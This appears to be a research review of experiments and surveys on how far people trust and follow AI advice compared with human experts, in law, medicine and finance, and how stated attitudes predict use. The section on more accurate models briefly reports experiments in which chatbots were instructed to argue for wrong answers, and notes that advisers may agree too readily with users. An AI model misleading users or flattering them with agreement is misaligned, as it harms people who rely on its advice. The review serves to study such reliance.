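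Some of the trust participants reported may also have been pleasure at being agreed with. Those who thought their adviser had sided with them more also thought it less manipulative, whether it was a human or an AI. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65, which may explain the AI's high ratings for effort.

Whether people follow advice also depends on the kind of question. A student who is unsure about a physics problem has good reason to think that a fluent adviser knows more than she does, but no adviser knows better than she does how much of her own money she wants to give away. The provisional sum that participants stated before talking to an adviser strongly predicted their final one.

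The high ratings are compatible with the polls in which Americans say they distrust AI. Each participant rated one adviser after a few minutes on a single topic, and the AI's ratings were high compared with those other participants gave untrained strangers. Someone could think well of the AI after such a conversation and still tell Quinnipiac's interviewers that they trust AI's information only some of the time.

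### Advice on law, medicine and money

In these experiments, researchers mostly asked people to read advice about somebody else's problem and say whether they would act on it. This lets researchers compare chatbots with professionals in fields where wrong advice can do real harm, but it measures intentions in imaginary cases.

#### Law

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, based on questions people had asked online, and got an answer to each from GPT-4o and from a British lawyer. Across three experiments, 288 UK residents each read one answer per problem, with half the answers from GPT-4o and half from a lawyer. In the first two experiments, they rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

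When Schneiders and colleagues hid the source of the advice, participants' average willingness to act on it was 7.23 for the AI's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second group also preferred the AI's advice, by 7.08 to 6.82. When participants knew the source, the scores were 7.42 for the AI and 7.30 for the lawyers, which is not a significant difference. People who knew they were reading AI advice were no less willing to act on it than people who didn't. The gap narrowed mostly because the lawyers' advice scored higher once readers knew who had written it.

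In the third experiment, another group guessed the source of the texts better than chance. The preference for AI advice in the first two experiments was therefore not simply a failure to see any difference between the texts.

The team did not score the advice for accuracy, so the ratings can't show whether this willingness was excessive. In one worrying case, a man whose father had been stuck on a speed bump asked about "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section supposedly prohibited. The lawyer guessed that he meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something else, and answered on that basis. The lawyer's answer was more hedged, full of "if" and "may", and a reader without legal training couldn't tell that it was the one based on a real statute.

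#### Medicine

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians graded the AI's answers. In the main comparison, 96 people imagined themselves as the patient and rated a mixture of answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the source:

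| Source of the answer | Trustworthy | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. Their trust in the inaccurate AI answers did not differ significantly from their trust in the doctors', and their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the three. They seem to have had little ability to tell good medical advice from bad by reading it.

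The title's claim that participants "over trust" the AI is harder to establish. An answer could count as low in accuracy even if one physician said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". These physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians grade AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been about as good as the hurried replies that doctors had posted. Participants also found the AI's answers easier to understand, which may be why those answers did so well.

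*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford trial in which 1,298 UK adults read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own judgment. The researchers then scored their decisions.

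The chatbot users made no better decisions than the others, although the same models did well on standard medical tests. Bean and colleagues found that people often did not know which details the chatbot needed, and that small changes in how they worded a question produced very different answers. The replies also tended to mix good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

People may follow only part of the advice they get. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her rash is probably an allergy, that she could try an antihistamine, and that she should see a doctor if it spreads or she develops a fever. She takes the antihistamine and forgets the rest. She has followed some of the advice but not the most important part. An experiment that scores only whether people agree with the AI would not capture this, nor would a survey that asks whether they followed its advice.

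#### Money

People do not always prefer a chatbot's writing style. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote eight financial problems, such as whether to pay off a credit card first, and had GPT-5.3 Instant answer them. They then rewrote each answer in two other styles, a professional financial planner's and an online forum's, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Separately, they varied whether a label gave the true source style, a false one or none.

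When 285 American adults ranked the three versions side by side, 47 percent put the planner's style first, 29 percent the forum's and 24 percent the AI's. The order was the same without labels. An "AI" label did not significantly change how people rated the advice, but an "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable. Seven percent said the displayed source had influenced their ranking, though people are not always aware of what influences them.

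This suggests that readers in the legal and medical experiments responded more to the writing, and perhaps to differences in content, than to their feelings about AI. The lawyers' answers were technical and the doctors' were often careless. A professional who explained the reasoning clearly might well have beaten the chatbot in both experiments.

Kapadia and colleagues also varied the stakes, which the UK trial could not do. Participants intended to rely on the advice less in high-stakes problems, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and worried more about the harm it might cause. The effect is small but suggests some caution when more is at risk. Participants' trust in a piece of advice was the strongest correlate of whether they would feel comfortable following it. This is unsurprising, since they answered both questions about the same text within a minute or so and did not have to act on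 the advice.

None of the legal, medical or financial experiments clearly showed that an AI label made readers less willing to act on the advice. However, the participants may have been less likely than other people to distrust AI, since all three teams recruited online and 75 percent of participants in the financial experiment used AI regularly or frequently.

### More accurate models

The models named in these experiments range from GPT-3 to ChatGPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any of them and has withdrawn GPT-4.5. The chatbots in the Oxford trial are at least ten months old. How much this matters depends on the finding. Physicians rated 44 percent of GPT-3's answers low in accuracy, but that is almost no guide to how accurate a chatbot's answers would be today. The finding that people can't recognise a wrong answer by reading it is less affected, because a newer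 model would not make them better at it.

More accurate advice justifies more reliance. Suppose the woman is right 70 percent of the time when she judges for herself whether a rash can wait, and a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time. If she can't tell its mistakes from its good answers, she does best by always following it, which cuts her error rate from 30 percent to 5 percent. Following it three times out of four, as participants in the UK trial reported doing, would then be too little reliance.

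A person can rely on an accurate chatbot to a sensible degree overall and still follow almost every mistake it makes. The rate of harmful reliance is the product of two things:

share of cases where the user follows wrong advice = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that the user follows

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, users followed 48 percent of the wrong advice they received. At that rate, a chatbot whose advice is wrong 30 percent of the time would mislead users in about 14 percent of cases, and one whose advice is wrong 3 percent of the time would mislead them in about 1.4 percent. Most experiments on overreliance measure the share of wrong advice that users follow, so they can report the same rate of overreliance for a model that is nearly always right as for one that often errs.

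A model's score on a test may also be a poor guide to the first factor. In the Oxford trial, users got only part of the models' medical knowledge out of them. A newer model that asks about fever before commenting on a rash might close much of that gap, but a trial with real users would have to confirm this.

Accuracy also doesn't help when a chatbot has instructions to mislead. The models that Jones and colleagues used could answer the questions correctly, but argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to. GPT-4.5 abandoned its false position in 4.6 percent of conversations on the questions that both models discussed, while GPT-5, the newer model, never did so in 702 conversations. Some questions, such as how much to give to charity, may have no correct answer for a better model to find, but an adviser can still do harm by agreeing too readily.

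Greater accuracy could make people less likely to question a chatbot's advice when it is wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied on the chatbot heavily from the start and cut back only after seeing it make mistakes. Users of a chatbot that rarely errs will seldom have that experience.

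## Do people who say they prefer human advice give AI advice less weight?

To answer this question, researchers have to record both what people say about an adviser and what they do with its advice on the same task. The first well-known experiments of this kind predate today's chatbots and used statistical formulas. Their results seemed to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people give a number more weight when they believe a formula produced it.

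### Betting on a formula

In three of their five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, participants ranked American states by how many airline passengers departed from them. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Most participants first saw how the model, a human forecaster (usually themselves), or both performed on 10 or 15 practice predictions. They then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the human's predictions or the model's.

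In every study, the human forecasters made more error than the model, by 15 to 29 percent when predicting students' success and 90 to 97 percent when ranking states. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83 percent saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, the difference was statistically significant even among those who had seen the model beat the human.

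Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first study, those who had seen no results gave the model 3.04 and themselves 2.70. Those who had seen both perform gave almost the same ratings to the model (2.63) and themselves (2.66), but most of them bet on themselves. In the largest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, but only 63 percent of them bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent if they had.

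These people relied on the model less than you would expect from their ratings. Jones and colleagues' participants did the opposite, following a chatbot and then giving it low ratings. Participants in the 2015 studies gave their ratings after betting, so some may have adjusted them to justify the bet. If they did, the mismatch between their opinions and choices was larger than it looks.

People had reason to lose confidence in the model. In the largest study, those who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Seeing its results lowered people's estimate to about 15. Although these people knew more about the model, they were still more likely than the first group to make the worse bet.

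### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues removed differences in accuracy by giving everyone the same advice. In their first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds (it was 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that it came from other people and the rest that an algorithm had calculated it.

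| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "human" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's position in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with one other participant as the human | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The team showed the materials from the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and offered them a chance to win $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than the human advice, but participants gave it about 0.1 more.

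People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of them. An average of so many guesses is usually far more accurate than a single guess, so the best weight for the algorithm was close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave the human advice 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been right, so they underused the algorithm more than the human advice.

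The preference also disappeared among specialists. Seventy people who worked in American national security answered forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. They gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants when both groups had an algorithm's advice.

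### Choosing an adviser and weighing its advice

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies preferred the model or had no clear preference if they had not seen it perform. They then repeated the airline task without showing anyone's results. Without having seen the model make mistakes, 88 percent of participants based their bonus on its estimate rather than another participant's, and 66 percent chose it over their own.

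The 22-point difference between those two figures arises mostly because participants trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's. Their confidence in the model was about the same in both cases. People who overrule a chatbot might also overrule a human adviser, so an experiment that only compares the chatbot's advice with participants' own opinions can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in their own judgment.

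Choosing also magnifies small differences of opinion. Suppose the woman who is guessing the price of a dental repair thinks the chatbot slightly worse at this than she is. She puts the variance of her own errors at 9 and of the chatbot's at 11. If she has to pick one estimate, she should pick her own, which gives the chatbot no influence at all. If she can combine them, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the chatbot's advice is

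9 ÷ (9 + 11) = 0.45

or nearly halfway. With exactly the same belief, she would count as averse to the chatbot in one experiment and as quite reliant on it in the other. For the same reason, one visible mistake can reverse a choice while barely changing the weight she ought to give.

One of the experiments in the table also had a group whose members could choose their adviser. Before seeing any advice, 39 of the 52 members chose the algorithm and 13 chose another participant. Those who chose the algorithm gave its advice a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.50 among people who were given the algorithm's advice without a choice. Those who chose a person gave that advice a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.35 among people who were given a person's advice without a choice. Getting the adviser they wanted seems to have made little difference to how much weight people gave the advice, although the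 13 who chose a person are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Preferences that do not affect the weight

Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu (2023) asked people whether they preferred human or algorithmic advice and measured how far each kind moved their estimates. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how far either kind moved them. The size of the shift depended on the distance between the advice and their own estimate.

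It makes sense that a preference for human advice would fade once the advice arrives. Before then, a person can judge it only by its source. Afterward, she can compare it with her own estimate. If she guessed $40 for the dental repair, she would draw very different conclusions about her guess and the adviser from advice of $60 than from advice of $400, whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

The distance between the first guess and the advice is the denominator of the weight of advice, so part of any effect of distance can be arithmetic. If the first guess is $40 and the advice is $41, someone who thinks in whole dollars can only score 0 or 1. If the advice is $60, she can score almost anything in between. Logg and colleagues looked for a related effect in their photograph experiment and found that people's first guesses did not predict the weight they gave the advice. That was a weak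 test, because first guesses of 143 and 183 pounds are equally far from advice of 163, so a correlation with the guess itself could miss an effect of distance.

The finding applies to people who already have the advice, because participants were given it and didn't have to decide whether to ask. Outside the laboratory, people must first choose whom to ask, and a preference for humans could affect that choice. In KFF's poll, people who had asked AI about their physical health were far more likely to trust it on health than people who had not. Someone who prefers doctors may therefore ask a chatbot less often than others do, but be influenced just as much by its reply when they do ask.

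### Hypothetical questions and real judgments

Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund (2024) attribute the conflicting results to how researchers measure preference. People favour humans when asked to imagine a situation and say which adviser they would prefer, but they favour the algorithm when they have to make a real judgment with the advice in front of them.

Some older experiments are consistent with this. In one described in Logg and colleagues' 2019 paper, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In other work the paper describes, people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they believed an "expert system" had made it. But these experiments differ in subject as well as realism. Someone could sensibly want a doctor's view on an operation and a computer's on a logic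 problem, whether or not either was hypothetical.

The studies by Dietvorst and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Their participants had to choose one forecaster, with real money at stake, and they turned away from the model after seeing its mistakes. At least under these conditions, making a real decision does not guarantee that people will favor a model's advice. The explanation may hold better when people weigh advice than when they choose an adviser.

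### Two attempts to combine the evidence

Two teams published meta-analyses of many experiments in 2025, and their results appear to disagree on whether people say they reject AI but accept it in practice.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants in *Not all AI is created equal*. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. They report that this aversion has shrunk over time and is smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that people are less averse to AI when they have to act.

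*AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 effects from 82,078 participants and found that appreciation of AI was stronger in measures of attitudes than in measures of behaviour. This suggests that people's stated views of AI are more favourable than their behaviour towards it.

#### Capability and personalization

Qin and colleagues argue that people favour AI for a task only if they see AI as more capable than humans at it and don't think it requires attention to the individual. When both conditions were met, participants preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50.

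*Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) is a press release from MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works. It reports that patients often prefer a doctor to an AI that is better at recognising skin cancer in images, because they feel that a medical decision should take account of their own circumstances. It also reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting.

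The first condition is close to a truism, since it amounts to people preferring AI where they think it is better. The task ratings came from coders, not from participants in the original experiments, so they capture common opinion about a task and can't show that a particular person's view of AI's ability changed what she did. The second condition adds more. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* reports that when the team replaced one or both conditions with how analytical or emotional a task is, none of the combinations significantly predicted appreciation.

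#### Where the two agree and disagree

The headline figures are closer than they look. The supplement gives an average for each of the four combinations of high or low capability and high or low need for personalization. With eight outliers excluded, these averages are 0.27, −0.43, −0.36 and −0.47, and only about a quarter of the effects belong to the one favourable group (0.27). Weighting each group by its number of effects gives an overall average of about −0.23, almost the same as Zehnle and colleagues' −0.21.

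The disagreement over words and deeds depends heavily on what counts as an attitude. Zehnle and colleagues' published analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, divides people's responses to AI into three kinds and separately marks the effects that measure behaviour:

| What researchers measured | Effects | Average difference from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, such as judgments of competence | 121 | −0.11 |
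| Feelings | 161 | −0.31 |
| Behavioural responses | 131 | −0.22 |
| *Separate coding:* effects marked as measuring behaviour | 67 | −0.14 |
| *Separate coding:* all other effects | 373 | −0.23 |

The average for thoughts and feelings combined is −0.22, the same as for behavioural responses. Comparing behaviour with judgments of competence suggests that people think better of AI than they act towards it, as Qin and colleagues concluded, but comparing behaviour with feelings suggests that people feel worse about AI than they act towards it. The 131 "behavioural responses" probably include many statements of intention, because the team marked only 67 effects in all as measuring behaviour. Those 67 are somewhat less negative than the rest, but the difference is not statistically significant.

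The evidence on each feature of realism alone is similarly thin. Aversion was slightly smaller in experiments with real incentives (−0.16 against −0.22) but slightly larger in field studies (−0.25 against −0.21). None of these differences is statistically significant, and only 21 of the 440 effects came from field studies. Several features together might show a clearer trend. The average of −0.14 for measures of behaviour matters more for Logg and Schlund's explanation. If real judgments generally produced appreciation, that average should favour AI, but it slightly favours humans.

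The decline over time is better supported. The average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Feelings about AI improved most, from −0.60 to −0.17, and judgments of its competence rose from −0.31 to 0.02. Behavioural responses rose only from −0.32 to −0.19. So by the early 2020s participants rated AI about as competent as humans but were still a little less inclined to use it. Zehnle and colleagues' data fit Qin and colleagues' conclusion fairly well here.

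#### Why they might differ

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest towards robots, at −0.83, though from only 13 effects. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Both findings can't be true of robots in general. The teams clearly collected different experiments, and people might well react differently to a robot that serves food than to one that drives a car. With so few effects, the choice of studies can decide the result.

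People's preferences also depend on whether the human is an expert. When Zehnle and colleagues grouped experiments by the type of human compared with AI, people preferred experts to AI by 0.27 but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). Logg and colleagues mostly compared algorithms with ordinary participants, which helps explain why they found so little aversion to algorithms. The woman with the rash may well prefer a doctor to a chatbot, but a chatbot to a stranger on a forum.

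Both teams found that results depended on the experiment's design. Zehnle and colleagues found twice as much aversion when the same participants responded to both AI and humans (−0.38) as when each person responded to only one (−0.19). Qin and colleagues found more pronounced appreciation when each person responded to only one. Polls that ask people to compare AI with professionals resemble the first design. Using a chatbot resembles the second, because someone reading its reply usually has no doctor's reply beside it. This difference alone could explain some of the gap between stated preference and reliance.

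Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about current chatbots. The latest article Qin and colleagues list is from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the latest studies Zehnle and colleagues include are from 2023. Chatbots may have weakened the objection about personalization in particular, since they respond to the details a person gives them. Readers in Schneiders and colleagues' study were about as willing to act on advice labelled as AI-generated as on a lawyer's, although each answer addressed a particular person's problem.

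About 80 percent of the effects in Zehnle and colleagues' data involved AI with extensive autonomy rather than advice in the ordinary sense. The average effect was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, and the latter is not distinguishable from zero. Results vary so much that the team estimates a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78.

Both teams compare averages from different experiments, with different tasks and participants. If researchers tend to measure attitudes in studies of sales forecasts and behaviour in studies of medicine, attitudes will look more favourable than behaviour even if every participant is consistent. Researchers have to measure attitudes and behaviour in the same people to find out whether those who think less of AI also rely on it less.

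### Trust ratings and following

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured both. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for how certain it was. Some participants also saw an explanation, and all participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims. Participants used 73 percent of its correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones.

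At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire on how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it more had followed its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so trust accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with following it on about 0.9 more of the eight claims. If both measures fit a bell curve, about 64 percent of people with above-average trust would also be above average in following the AI, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

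Some of the other 82 percent may also be related to trust. Eight decisions are a rough measure of a person's tendency to follow an AI, and a few questionnaire items are a rough measure of trust. Such imprecision normally makes a correlation look weaker than it is. However, participants rated the system after using it, so some may have trusted it because they had just relied on it and seen nothing go wrong.

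#### An inconsistency in the results

Warren and colleagues also report the correlation between trusting the AI and following its advice separately for the three groups in their experiment, which saw different kinds of explanation. All three correlations are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Taken literally, these figures mean that people who trusted the AI more followed it less in every group, even though they followed it more when the groups are combined.

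Such reversals can occur in statistics, but only if the groups differ enough from each other, and these did not. The part of a combined correlation that comes from differences between groups can be no larger than the square root of the share of variation in following that lies between them. The team's test results imply a share of about 1.75 percent:

largest possible contribution from differences between groups = √0.0175 ≈ 0.13

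If the correlation is negative within every group, the overall correlation can be at most 0.13, not 0.425, so one of the two results must be wrong or mislabelled.

The negative figures are more likely to be wrong than the overall correlation, which agrees with the other statistics Warren and colleagues report for it and with their description of the result. The three negative figures average −0.29, exactly the overall correlation the team reports between trust and *use of the evidence*. These figures may well have been calculated for use of the evidence and then described as correlations with following advice. If so, they don't undermine the main result.

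Sun, a member of the team, reprinted the paper in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The data come from the same 208 people, so the thesis does not independently confirm either figure.

#### What low trust changed

The positive correlation does not contradict Himmelstein and Budescu, who asked which kind of adviser people preferred. The other team asked how much people trusted a particular AI after eight decisions with it. By the correspondence principle, that trust should be more closely related to behaviour than a general preference is.

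Participants who trusted the AI less were also more likely to say they had based their decisions on the evidence. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The relation is weak, with trust accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in how often people used the evidence. But checking was unusually easy. The documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64 percent of participants opened both for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent did so.

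Weight of advice can't measure this kind of caution. A woman who doubts a chatbot, checks its answer and finds it correct may then adopt that answer completely. Her score would be 1, the same as that of someone who believed the chatbot at once.

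## Which better predicts later reliance on AI: what people say or what they do?

Most experiments on AI advice measure trust and reliance within an hour of each other. To predict how far people will defer to AI next year, a researcher needs a measure that works over a longer period. She could ask the woman with the rash what she thinks of AI in general, whether she trusts this chatbot on health, whether she intends to follow the advice it has just given her, and how often she has asked it for advice before.

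The first three are about what the woman thinks or plans, and the fourth is about what she has done. Psychologists compared predictors like these for decades before chatbots existed, and their results are a reasonable starting point.

### Attitudes, intentions and habits

Early research found that attitudes predicted behavior poorly. Wicker (1969), in *Attitudes versus Actions*, reviewed 42 studies on subjects from race to breastfeeding. A few found correlations between attitudes and behavior as high as 0.60, but most were low, and Wicker concluded that attitudes usually have little or no relation to what people do.

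Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and future behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, a larger meta-analysis, found an average of 0.41, which fell to 0.30 when social pressure to act and the difficulty of acting were both higher than usual. Asking a chatbot about a rash is easy and nobody is pressing the woman to do it, so attitudes should predict it fairly well.

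Stated attitudes predict behaviour best when they concern the act itself, as Ajzen and Fishbein argued. Glasman and Albarracín tested this in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006) with 128 groups, totalling 4,598 people, who had just formed an opinion of something unfamiliar, such as a set of puzzles or a proposed university exam. The average correlation between opinion and later behaviour was 0.52. It was 0.58 when researchers asked about an act, such as voting for the exam, and 0.44 when they asked about the thing itself, such as the exam.

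Two of their other results may help explain why polls about AI predict its use poorly. Attitudes and behavior had a correlation of 0.54 when people stated their attitude and acted in similarly private or public circumstances, but 0.37 when one was public and the other private. Someone who tells an interviewer she distrusts AI, then asks a chatbot questions when she is alone, is closer to the second case. The correlation was also lower when people had mixed information about the subject (0.43) than when it was all favorable or all unfavorable (0.55), and most people have heard both good and bad things about AI.

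The average of 0.52 is probably near the upper limit for attitudes, because nearly all of these studies took place in laboratories with students. In 44 percent of cases the researchers measured behaviour immediately after the attitude, and in the rest they waited two weeks at most.

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, summarise six meta-analyses of studies that measured behaviour at a later date. The average correlation with later behaviour was 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions. Controlling for past behaviour reduced these to 0.14 and 0.22, so past behaviour accounts for about half of what attitudes and intentions seem to predict. Controlling for intentions as well reduced the figure for attitudes to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

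This comparison slightly favours past behaviour over attitudes. Researchers usually measure past and later behaviour with the same kind of question, and someone who exaggerates how often she exercises will probably do so both times. Her two answers will then match more closely than her actual behaviour on the two occasions.

#### Frequent and rare acts

Past behaviour does not always predict best. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, combined 64 studies, most of which measured behaviour one or two weeks after the predictors. They separated acts that people can perform daily or weekly in a stable setting from those that come up once or twice a year in changing circumstances:

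| Correlation with later behaviour | All studies | Frequent acts, stable settings | Rare acts, changing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Intention | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Attitude | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ouellette and Wood attribute the difference to habit. People who repeat an act in the same setting come to do it with little thought, so the setting can trigger it. When an act is rare or the setting changes, they have to think about what to do, and their intentions guide them. The separate figures for past behaviour are based on only five studies each, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.27 is much larger than chance would produce.

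By this evidence, the best predictor of reliance on AI depends on the kind of reliance. Many people open a chatbot every day in the same place, and their past use should predict well whether they will open it again. But about half of the people who ask AI about their health do so only occasionally, and for them, intentions may be a better predictor than past behavior. Everyday use can also lead to health questions, since someone who uses a chatbot all day at work might ask it about a rash simply because it is already open.

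Following a specific piece of advice, such as to put off seeing a doctor about a rash, is rarer still, so people have no habit of doing it. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, the intention people stated after the conversation strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice, though experience with chatbots also helped predict this.

But nobody can measure such an intention far in advance. A pollster can't ask the woman in January whether she will follow advice she will receive in June. Intentions can also change in the meantime. Conner and Norman cite research in which intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among those with unstable ones.

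#### What happens when intentions change

A correlation doesn't show that an intention caused the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. According to Conner and Norman, intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour changed by 0.36. In 15 other experiments, researchers failed to change intentions, yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some of the 0.36 therefore probably had other causes, such as people becoming more confident that they could carry out the behaviour.

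Attitudes also affect behaviour. Conner and Norman describe a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 interventions that improved people's attitudes by 0.47 standard deviations and changed their behaviour by 0.38. A person's attitude may help shape their habits and plans, even if it adds little to a forecast that already accounts for them.

### Following the same users over time

To apply this to AI, researchers would have to measure people's trust and use, then measure the same people's use again later. Few studies have done this, and most of those had students as participants.

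Zhang (2026), in *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, surveyed 524 Chinese undergraduates four times between June 2024 and December 2025. Students who trusted generative AI more at the start were more likely to intend to keep using it 18 months later. The standardised coefficient was 0.40, so a one-standard-deviation difference in early trust went with a 0.40-standard-deviation difference in later intention.

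That is a strong association for such a long interval, but the outcome is an intention, and Zhang did not allow for what students intended at the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that trust and intention had a correlation of 0.5 in the first survey, and that early and late intention had a correlation of 0.6. The coefficient for trust would then fall to

(0.40 − 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.13

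so most of what trust seemed to predict would have been there from the beginning. The sample also consisted almost entirely of women studying humanities and social sciences.

Zhang's results show that trust and concern can rise together. Students' trust fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Their ethical concerns also fell and then rose sharply, while their concerns about the technology itself fell throughout. A poll taken towards the end that asked only about ethics might have suggested that these students were turning against AI.

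*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024) surveyed 222 students in the Netherlands who already used ChatGPT, asking them the same questions twice, eight months apart. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average use fell from 3.67 to 3.05 and their trust from 3.84 to 3.08. Students whose trust fell further tended to cut their use more, with a coefficient of 0.386. Because both changes took place over the same eight months, either trust or use may have fallen first, or something else may have lowered both.

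Surprisingly, early and later use had a correlation of −0.25. Students who used ChatGPT most at the start tended to use it slightly less than the others eight months later, so predicting later use from early use would have been less accurate in this group than guessing at random. The averages, spreads and test result that Polyportis reports imply the same correlation, so the figure isn't a misprint. The same calculation for trust gives about −0.13.

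New rules on AI at Dutch universities might explain part of this reversal if they affected the heaviest users most. Polyportis suggests such rules as one reason students felt less in control of their use by the second survey. There may also be a problem with the data, since most habits don't reverse in eight months. Either way, the study is a poor basis for claiming that either past use or trust predicts later use of AI.

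### Whether use raises trust

The link between trust and use in the American polls also appears in China and Britain. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, the coefficient linking trust to frequency of use was 0.308. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found a similar pattern among 115 British university students and say frequent use "increased trust". But, like the polls, a single survey can't show whether trust or use came first.

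The two surveys differ on how knowledge of AI relates to trust. The Chinese respondents who rated their AI literacy as high trusted AI much more (0.690), but the British students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less. People may trust a tool more when they feel competent using it but less when they know how it produces an answer.

#### A trial with a government chatbot

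An older experiment gives the best evidence that contact with a chatbot can raise trust. In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, asked 5,019 people to find information on mock government websites. One task was about health. In the other, participants had to work out whether a landlord could legally raise the rent by 35 percent during a fixed-term tenancy, and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a website without a chatbot or to one of four versions with a chatbot.

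In BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), 46 percent of people without a chatbot agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 53 to 59 percent of those who had one. The share was highest, at 59 percent, for the two versions in which the chatbot filled the whole page. One of these warned people about the risks of AI, but the warning made no difference to the share.

BIT concludes that exposure changes attitudes more than knowledge does. But every participant who saw the warning also saw a chatbot, so the trial shows only that this warning did not cancel the effect of exposure. It did not test the effect of a warning on its own.

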